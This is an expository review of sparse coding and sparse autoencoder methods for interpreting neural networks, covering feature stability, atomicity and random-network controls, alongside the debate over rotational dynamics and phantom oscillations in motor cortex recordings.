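The program had no information about neurons or edges, so accurate reconstruction and sparsity are enough to produce filters like these from photographs. This does not show that the cortex follows a sparsity principle, because Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters by looking for independent components, and Olshausen and Field expected other methods to do so too. The resemblance may depend more on the structure of photographs than on which principle is applied to them. Olshausen and Field also left much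 unexplained, including why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion and why complex cells respond as they do. Later researchers questioned whether the cortex could use their learning rule, since each connection between neurons would need information about the receptive fields of distant cells.

A year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) extended the model's predictions from the shape of the filters to the responses of the units. In an overcomplete dictionary the patterns overlap, and a pattern that partly fits an edge stays inactive if another fits it better. A unit's response is therefore not a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, whereas in standard ICA it is. This might explain why the responses of simple cells deviate slightly from such a sum, though other mechanisms could also cause this.

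### Three directions in two dimensions

With an overcomplete dictionary, there are more unknown strengths than equations, so the equations alone don't determine the strengths. For example, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) are three directions of length 1 in a plane. The vector (3, 4) could be 5C, 3A + 4B, or any weighted average of the two. If only one direction can be active at a time, it must be 5C. A penalty on the sum of the strengths also selects 5C, because its strengths sum to 5 and those of 3A + 4B sum to 7.

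To prove the general rule, suppose two codes, each with at most k active entries, produce the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a code with at most 2k non-zero entries that produces the zero vector. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, only the all-zero code can do this, so the two codes must be identical. In the example, any two of the three directions are independent, which is enough for k = 1. For k = 2 we would need four independent directions, and a plane has at most two. The vector (3, 3), for instance, has two such codes, 3A + 3B and 0.75A + 3.75C.

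David Donoho and, separately, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao made this rule practical in the 2000s by developing compressed sensing. It requires the 2k directions to be independent by a margin, so that small errors in the vector cause only small errors in the code. Random directions meet this condition with high probability even when they greatly outnumber the dimensions. For a fixed k, the number of dimensions has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of directions. A space with a few thousand dimensions can therefore hold very many features, as long as few are active at once.

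Sparsity also helps when the directions are unknown and an analyst must find them from the data alone. If A, B and C are active one at a time, the data lie on three lines running out from the centre, like the radial streaks that Thurstone looked for, and the directions of these lines make up the dictionary. ICA could return at most two directions here. When two features are active at a time in a larger space, the data for each pair lie in a plane. The plane for A and B meets the plane for A and D along a single line, which gives the direction of A.

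This works only if A occurs without B on some occasions. Suppose that every text in a collection that mentions wings also mentions feathers, and vice versa. A text with strengths of 3 for wings and 4 for feathers fits two descriptions equally well:

3 × wings + 4 × feathers = 7 × wings + 4 × (feathers − wings)

Both have two active entries, and a similar rewriting works for any other strengths. A text about feathers alone would distinguish the two dictionaries, because the first would represent it with one entry and the second with two. Without such texts, neither a better algorithm nor more data of the same kind can separate the two features.

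### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this spare room to represent more features than they have dimensions, giving each feature its own direction that overlaps slightly with the others. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives two reasons this could work. High-dimensional spaces contain a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and few features are active at once. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. If 30 other features are active with a strength of 1 each, their overlaps add an error of about 0.2 to the reading of any one feature. With 1,000 active, the error would be about 1.1, larger than the signal. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to pass many features through a few dimensions. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more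 of them than they had dimensions.

Superposition is one possible cause of mixed selectivity. It forces at least some neurons to mix features, because there are not enough neurons to go round. But neurons can mix variables without it. The essay gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, using the fact that

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Its neurons look mixed because they respond to both x and y. Since there are only two variables, a rotation can separate them, which is impossible for superposed features. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, nonlinear mixing spread a few task variables over many dimensions, whereas superposition packs many features into few dimensions.

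*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines three lines of research to explain why a network's activations should be sums of directions, a question the work above leaves open. First, identifiability theorems show that networks trained to classify recover the variables behind their data up to a linear mixture. Second, compressed sensing gives conditions under which sparse coding can undo the mixture. Third, tests with people show whether the result is interpretable, since there is no list of the true variables to compare it with.

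An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), illustrates the first step with pictures. Adding an image network's activations for an elephant to its activations for a pink ball gave a result close to its activations for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Adding the pictures pixel by pixel gave no comparable match. But the theorem behind this step requires that training has found the best possible solution and that every variable matters for the task, and neither condition is easy to check in a large model.

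The third step matters because the choice of axes can greatly affect how well people make sense of them, even when it has little effect on prediction. In a 2012 experiment on word meanings, Brian Murphy and colleagues compared sparse, non-negative components of word vectors with components from a method closely related to PCA. The two sets predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. But on a test of how coherent each component's words were to people, the sparse components scored 92% and the others 46%.

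### An encoder in place of a search

Olshausen and Field's first step runs a separate search for every patch, which is slow when the data are billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single calculation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

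x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector and f holds the feature strengths. The function σ makes the strengths non-negative and sets most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all the weights together to minimise the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, which is essentially the same objective as in 1996.

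The shortcut can fail where the search succeeds, as the three directions in the plane show. In the simplest design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder's output for C should be positive for the vector (3, 4) and zero when only A or only B is active. For the output to be zero at every strength of A, the weight on the first coordinate cannot be positive. The same holds for B and the second coordinate. But then the output for (3, 4) cannot be positive either. A threshold helps only by making the output zero when C is weak as well.

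Another design, TopK, restores some of the competition between features. It calculates a value for every feature and keeps only the k largest. If the encoder simply projects (3, 4) onto A, B and C, it gets 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, it keeps C at a strength of 5, which is correct. But when several features are active at once, their overlaps can put the wrong features among the k largest.

Researchers had applied sparse dictionaries to word vectors for years, and Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders build directly on that work. In 2023, two groups, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and found many features that were easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024, a group at OpenAI scaled the method up to GPT-4, and a group at Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of up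 to 34 million features.

Bricken's group also found that features depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. This effect, called feature splitting, could mean that larger dictionaries describe the same things in finer detail, or that there is no correct list of features to find.

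### Different seeds, different features

The simplest test of whether an autoencoder finds a fixed set of features is to train it twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

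Dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features across random seeds. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

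Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of just 0.10. This is a problem for researchers who had hoped to verify a model's safety by listing all its features, because a feature for deception, for example, may be missing from the list due to the random seed used to train the dictionary.

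Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of what the model uses. But their 30% figure depends partly on how a match is defined. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a layer of GPT-2. They compared only the decoder directions and allowed several features to match the same one. On this easier test, a typical feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs.

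Features varied widely around this average. About 52% were stable, returning in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Like a high ICASSO score, reappearance does not prove that a feature is real. But checking for it exposes many doubtful features that checking for a good description would miss, including most of those that autoencoders find in untrained networks.

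The amount of instability also depends on the design of the autoencoder:

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. It had a third as many unstable features as the larger TopK version while explaining as much variance, so accurate reconstruction does not by itself explain the instability.

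Training a sparse autoencoder on more data makes its features more stable, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B's activations. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already nearly as good, but only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the large run. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features have stabilized. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

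All these comparisons are based on the angle between directions, but two similar directions may not be interchangeable in use. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing either of two matched features changes the network's output in the same way.

### Stable subspaces under unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that the unstable features from different runs described the same thing in different ways. They found that the space spanned by one run's unstable features also captured those of other runs well, although the individual directions differed. This is the rotation problem, confined to one part of the activation space.

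They built an artificial case to show how it can arise. In a space of 32 dimensions, they placed 80 ordinary features and another 20 that all lay in a single plane. They made each data point by adding eight features together, then trained autoencoders from several seeds. The autoencoders recovered the 80 ordinary features almost every time, but recovered a feature in the plane only about a quarter of the time. When 20 directions share two dimensions, many other sets of directions fit the data nearly as well.

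The experiment shows that this mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every such feature in a real model. The shared space in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was around 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of random directions. The evidence for a shared space depends on how far the measured figures exceed that baseline.

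### The wrong size, or no right size

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size could be the correct one. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to insert features from a larger dictionary into it. In autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, some insertions made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. Others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest feature in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

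To test whether features could be broken down further, they trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the first one's 49,152 feature directions from 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, fame, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A network might well have a separate direction for Einstein that happens to lie near those for science and Germany.

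Leask and colleagues attribute such compound features to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though a feature such as "blue square" is a combination and not a basic unit.

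### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They assume that a true dictionary of M directions exists, and that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K of these directions with positive strengths. They also assume that any 2K of the directions are independent by a margin, as compressed sensing requires. Finally, they assume that every combination of K features occurs in the data, and that the strengths vary freely enough that they do not fall into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

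From this they prove that the dictionary is rigid. Suppose the true dictionary has 100,000 features, with at most 50 active at once. Any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly, however large that dictionary is, must use at least 50 features on some input. If it has fewer than 100,000 features, it must sometimes use 100 or more. If it has exactly 100,000 and never uses more than 50, it is the true dictionary, apart from the order of the features. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and had a computer check the proofs, so the open question is whether the assumptions hold. No real autoencoder rebuilds activations exactly, and ordinary text does not contain every combination of 50 features. Peng and colleagues also say that the theorem does not show that atomic features exist.

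A second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. If K is chosen correctly and no feature always accompanies another, a dictionary of a given size recovers the most common atomic features, and a larger one recovers those and more. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features certain to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 4,096, that number is 64 times an unknown constant.

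To test the principle's predictions, they trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. This is far more than the theorem guarantees and hard to reconcile with the idea that features keep splitting into finer ones as dictionaries grow.

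They then trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched from one collection to another, compared with at most 15%, and usually around 1%, of principal components. The high figures are less striking because one of the five collections contained the data of the other four. PCA is also a weak baseline, since many of its later components have nearly equal variances and small changes in the data can rotate them freely. Still, the lowest figure for the dictionaries, 26%, is well above the best PCA result.

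Their third prediction was that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. The table shows results for a Gemini feature for inputs that start with the letter "a". For each two-letter beginning, it gives the share of inputs that activated the feature.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
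| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues compare the features of small dictionaries to molecules. A dictionary with 512 entries has room for just one feature for the whole family. With 2,048 entries, the dictionary can use fewer active features by learning ones that each combine "a" with a particular second letter. One entry then replaces two, and the general feature no longer covers those inputs. The largest dictionary has room for the general feature and the specific ones separately. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features, so the cause may be the wrong choice of sparsity more than dictionary size.

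### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is about which features to count. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Those 2,900 can all be stable while most of the other 98% depend on the seed. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were rarer. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency at the extremes, although a fair number of their unshared features were active fairly often. The recovery principle predicts the new features that Leask and colleagues found in larger dictionaries, so those features don't contradict it.

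The argument about blue squares is consistent with the uniqueness theorem because the two rest on different assumptions about feature strengths. If blue and square are each simply present or absent, one direction can represent "blue square" exactly, so sparse coding favors the nine-feature dictionary, which uses fewer active features than the true one. If their strengths vary independently, as the theorem assumes, a single direction cannot represent both a strong blue with a weak square and the reverse, so the nine-feature dictionary fails. Which case applies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between features. For example, a text can be more or less about music, but it either contains a given word or does not.

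The theorem doesn't cover the crowded plane in Gerasimov's artificial data either. Its independence condition would require any 16 of the plane's 20 directions to be independent, which is impossible in two dimensions. A network could have atomic features in most of its activation space and no identifiable ones in regions like this plane.

Studies disagree about what happens as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, and Leask and colleagues found compound features in large dictionaries, whereas Peng and colleagues expect compounds to separate with size. Relative size does not explain the difference, since Leask's dictionary of 49,152 features had 64 for each dimension of its layer and the largest Gemini dictionary had 43. Sparsity might explain it, since Leask's autoencoder had about 42 active features on average and Peng's had 128. But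 in the experiments on seeds, allowing TopK autoencoders more active features made them less stable. The activations also differ, since Leask's describe a single token in the middle of a computation and Peng's describe a whole text at the end of one. Until someone varies size, sparsity and seed together on the same layer, the evidence that common features are stable will remain much stronger than the evidence that the others become stable as dictionaries grow.

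## Rotating activity in motor cortex and the question of chance

A component can come back in every run and still say little about the system, because the method or some simple property of the data may be enough to produce it. Neuroscientists argued about this over the motor cortex, where earlier work had asked which variable each neuron represents, such as the direction of a reach or the pull of a muscle. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, instead treated the neurons together as a dynamical system, in which present activity largely determines how the activity changes next:

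dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r is the vector of all firing rates, f is an unknown function and u is input from elsewhere. A pendulum's current position and velocity, for example, determine what both will be a moment later, and plotting one against the other traces a loop. On this view, a neuron's tuning to direction or speed is incidental.

### Fitting a rotation

Churchland and colleagues analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, and another 364 recordings of single neurons or small clusters from implanted electrode arrays. The monkeys waited for a signal and then made straight or curved reaches, with 27 to 108 kinds of reach in each of nine data sets. To look for rotation, the researchers developed a method called jPCA:

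1. Average each neuron's firing rate over repetitions of the same reach, and rescale the rates so that the most active neurons do not dominate.
2. At each moment, subtract the neuron's average over all kinds of reach, which leaves only the differences between reaches.
3. Apply PCA and keep six components. The state of the population at any moment is then a vector x of six numbers.
4. Over 200 milliseconds around the start of the movement, find the matrix M that best predicts the change in x from x itself, dx/dt = Mx, allowing only skew-symmetric matrices.
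5. Plot the activity in the plane where the fitted rotation is fastest.

In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, so the diagonal is zero. In two dimensions the equation becomes

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

At the point (1, 0) the change is (0, ω), and at (0, 1) it is (−ω, 0). The change is always at right angles to x, so the point circles the origin at ω radians per second. In six dimensions, the matrix describes rotations in three perpendicular planes, each with its own speed.

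The fit returns a plane of fastest rotation for any data, so the plot alone is weak evidence that the activity rotates. Churchland and colleagues therefore compared the fit of this matrix, which can only rotate the activity, with that of an unrestricted matrix, which can also stretch and shrink it. In the motor cortex, the restricted matrix predicted the changes in activity nearly as well, even though it has 15 free numbers and the unrestricted one has 36.

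The first plane captured 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). Each data set typically had two or three such planes, which together captured 50–70% of the variance. The activity rotated for only 1 to 1.5 cycles, but in the same direction for every reach, even when two reaches went opposite ways. The neurons' activity while the monkey waited to reach determined where the rotation started.

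To see whether tuning could explain this, the researchers simulated one population of neurons tuned to velocity and speed, and another that combined position, velocity and acceleration, much as in Todorov's muscle model. Neither population rotated consistently, and neither did recordings from the monkeys' muscles. Two rotations of fixed frequency could still reproduce the shoulder muscle's activity, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. These high correlations are less impressive because the researchers could adjust the size and phase of both rotations separately for each reach.

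Comparing fast and slow reaches gave a more demanding test. If the neurons represented velocity, their activity should unfold faster in a faster reach. But the fitted rotation was slightly slower in fast reaches than in slow ones, at 8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 against 13.5 in another. The loop it traced was larger in fast reaches. Churchland and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex is best understood as "an engine of movement" rather than a list of movement parameters.

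### Waves from smooth noise

PCA can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation. Maxwell Shinn (2023) called these phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that they appear when signals are smooth or when the data contain copies of a signal shifted in time.

Four instants are enough to show this. Draw four independent random numbers and arrange them in a circle. At each instant, let the signal be the sum of two neighbouring numbers divided by √2. Every instant then has variance 1. Neighbouring instants share one random number, so their covariance is 0.5, and opposite instants have a covariance of 0. Over many such signals, PCA finds these patterns:

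| Pattern over the four instants | Variance along it |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The two middle patterns are one cycle of a cosine and one cycle of a sine. Plotting one against the other gives the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which make a full turn around a circle, although the data are averaged noise.

The reason is that the covariance between two instants depends only on the gap between them. Call it c(u) for a gap of u. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the wave cos(kt) gives, at time t, the sum over all gaps of c(u) cos(k(t + u)). This equals

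cos(kt) × Σ c(u) cos(ku) − sin(kt) × Σ c(u) sin(ku)

The last sum is zero because c(u) is the same for forward and backward gaps. This leaves the original wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and therefore a principal component. Smooth signals have most of their variance in slow waves, so these are the first components. The sine and cosine of each frequency have equal variance, so PCA cannot determine the phase, which is another case of the rotation problem.

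*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere. A simulation by Konstantin (2012) gets the same effect from 1,000 copies of one random signal, each with a random delay. The delays make every instant statistically alike, so the covariance between two instants again depends mainly on the time between them. In finite recordings, the components are only approximately waves.

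Firing rates are smooth, partly because researchers smooth them, so we should expect wave-like components in motor cortex activity. But smoothness alone does not explain why the loops turned the same way on every reach. If the activity were independent noise on each reach, some loops would turn clockwise and others anticlockwise.

### A sequence of neurons

A simpler arrangement, in which neurons peak in a consistent order, does make every loop turn the same way. If one neuron always peaks a little before another, a plot of one firing rate against the other is a loop that always turns in the same direction. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed one of Churchland's data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by the time of their peak firing, they found roughly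 the same order for every reach.

They then simulated 218 neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each fired a single burst, one millisecond after the neuron before it, with a random strength in each condition. jPCA found circles in these data too, but only when the sequence started 150 milliseconds later in half the conditions or when the researchers skipped subtracting the average over conditions. Without either change, it returned noise, because the subtraction removed most of a sequence that was nearly the same in every condition. When all the neurons fired at once, no version of the analysis produced circles.

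Dyer and Kording cite this work as showing that jPCA finds rotations "even if they do not exist". That overstates the result, since jPCA needed a sequence in the data to find rotations. The simulation also suggests that the subtraction, which Lebedev and colleagues call arbitrary, made Churchland's test stricter. Churchland's team aligned the recordings on the start of the movement, so delays as long as 150 milliseconds are unlikely to explain their result, although smaller timing differences might contribute.

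Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the recordings into a circle and a figure of eight, and the fitted weights worked on reaches not used in the fitting. This does not mean that the motor cortex computes figures of eight, because obtaining a shape chosen in advance is weak evidence, as with target rotation in factor analysis. jPCA has less freedom than this regression, since it searches only six components and must use the same matrix at every moment.

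Their more serious objection is that a rotation does not show why neurons fire in sequence. The neurons may drive one another, receive a common input with different delays, or belong to successive stages of processing. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes that the rotations come from waves of activity spreading through the tissue, and lists uses of jPCA in areas as different as the visual and prefrontal cortex. In later recordings from the motor cortex, however, the rotations were weak or absent when monkeys grasped objects.

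### Surrogates for a whole population

Ordinary shuffling is a poor control here because it destroys known correlations as well as the rotation, so a difference between real and shuffled data could come from losing either. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, which looked for rotations in people with paralysis, explains that firing rates from many neurons are complex enough for an experimenter to find many kinds of pattern in them by chance.

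In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, who had helped to develop jPCA, published a test that keeps the simpler structure. They arranged the data in a block with three sides, for times, neurons and conditions, and preserved the averages along each side and three sets of covariances:

- Covariances between times record how similar the activity is at two moments, and so include its smoothness.
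- Covariances between neurons record which neurons rise and fall together.
- Covariances between conditions record which reaches evoke similar activity.

*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the method formally. Among the probability distributions with the required averages and covariances, the method chooses the one with the greatest entropy, so that it adds as little further structure as possible. The surrogates drawn from this distribution match the recording's averages and covariances on average, but individual surrogates can differ. An experimenter can preserve only the covariances between times, or add those between neurons and then those between conditions, to see which of them produces the effect. If the real data score higher than nearly all the surrogates, the effect is stronger than these statistics alone would produce.

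Elsayed and Cunningham applied the test to two published findings. The rotations in the motor cortex were stronger than those in surrogates that preserved all three sets of covariances. The other finding was that, in the task Kobak and colleagues used to demonstrate demixed PCA, the prefrontal cortex has separate readouts for the frequency of a vibration and for the monkey's decision. The surrogates contained comparable readouts. Researchers can still use these readouts to decode the vibration, but their existence follows from simpler facts about the recordings, so it is not separate evidence of how the population is organised.

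The motor result therefore rules out phantom oscillations, and correlations between neurons or reaches, as a full explanation, but it doesn't answer Lebedev's objection. The surrogates preserve how times covary and how neurons covary, but not which neuron fires at which time, so a travelling wave could also pass the test. A failed test is ambiguous too, because the recording may just have included too few neurons. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, the rotations stopped being significant when the researchers sampled fewer neurons.

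That study found rotations in both motor and somatosensory cortex when monkeys corrected for a push on the arm. A network that controlled a limb using sensory feedback also produced rotations, so they don't necessarily mean that motor cortex generates the pattern on its own. Churchland and colleagues had expected feedback to play some part, but pointed out that it cannot explain the first 150 milliseconds or so, before the hand has moved.

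Evidence that does not depend on finding circles supports their broader claim. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* tested whether neural data can be described more compactly across neurons or across conditions. In idealised linear models, activity that reflects outside variables is simpler across neurons, while activity that drives itself is simpler across conditions. All the visual cortex recordings were simpler across neurons, and all the motor cortex recordings were simpler across conditions. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only the dynamical ones reproduced this result. This makes it less plausible that motor cortex activity encodes a list of movement parameters, but it does not show what circuit produces the dynamics.

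### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

For an artificial network, researchers can destroy everything the network has learned and keep the rest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

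- the trained model
- the model at the start of its training
- a model in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced every weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept
- a control in which the trained model received new random noise in place of each word, so that even the same word looked different each time

The main autoencoders had 64 features for each dimension of the layer, with 32 active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature using the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

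In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction metrics were also often similar. A high average score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

A random network might give good features because it preserves sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose the vector for a word is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse z the same, so an autoencoder can recover features of the text that the network has only passed on. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear networks make their inputs sparser. They did not establish which effect matters more.

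The averages did not show how the features differed between the trained and randomised models. In the randomised models, many features responded to a single word, such as "tasks" or "papers", and so were easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model but not in those of the randomised ones. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

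Earlier results were more favourable to the scores. Bricken's group had found that the scores separated trained from random models with one layer, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. Random networks may have an advantage on text because many meaningful words are rare, while a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, need not be. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models. Their control shows that a feature's score alone is not enough to attribute it to training. Stability across seeds remains a useful further check.

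### Autoencoders with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network and prevents part of the autoencoder from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the dictionary or the encoder at random values. In a third version, the dictionary directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They compared these versions with ordinary autoencoders, mainly on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, and report these headline scores:

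| Measure | Fully trained | With restricted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction to 0.8 still lets the dictionary learn a great deal. A direction of length 1 can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Freezing the dictionary completely is a cleaner control, though the encoder can still learn when to use each random direction. These comparisons show that the measures barely distinguish a freely learned dictionary from a heavily restricted one, but not that the learned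 dictionary is random.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, one popular design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this second test, so a dictionary can reconstruct data well and still be largely wrong.

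### Knockoffs for single features

Comparisons with random networks and frozen dictionaries test a whole set of features. A researcher may instead want to know which individual features carry information about something, such as whether a film review is positive. With thousands of candidates, some will correlate with the answer by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected features that correlate only by chance.

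Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled this rate with knockoffs, a method that Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but no information about the answer beyond what the real features already provide. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a layer of Pythia 70M and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then learned to predict the sentiment from all 512 features and their 512 knockoffs together. Each feature's score is

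W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least t. The method selects every feature with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Here t was 0.158 and 129 features passed, which means that at most 11 can have lost by that much.

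The 10% limit applies to the average over repetitions of the procedure, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. The limit also depends on the knockoffs being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, while the activations of a sparse autoencoder are never negative and often exactly zero. If the classifier can use that difference, useless features may score higher than their knockoffs too often.

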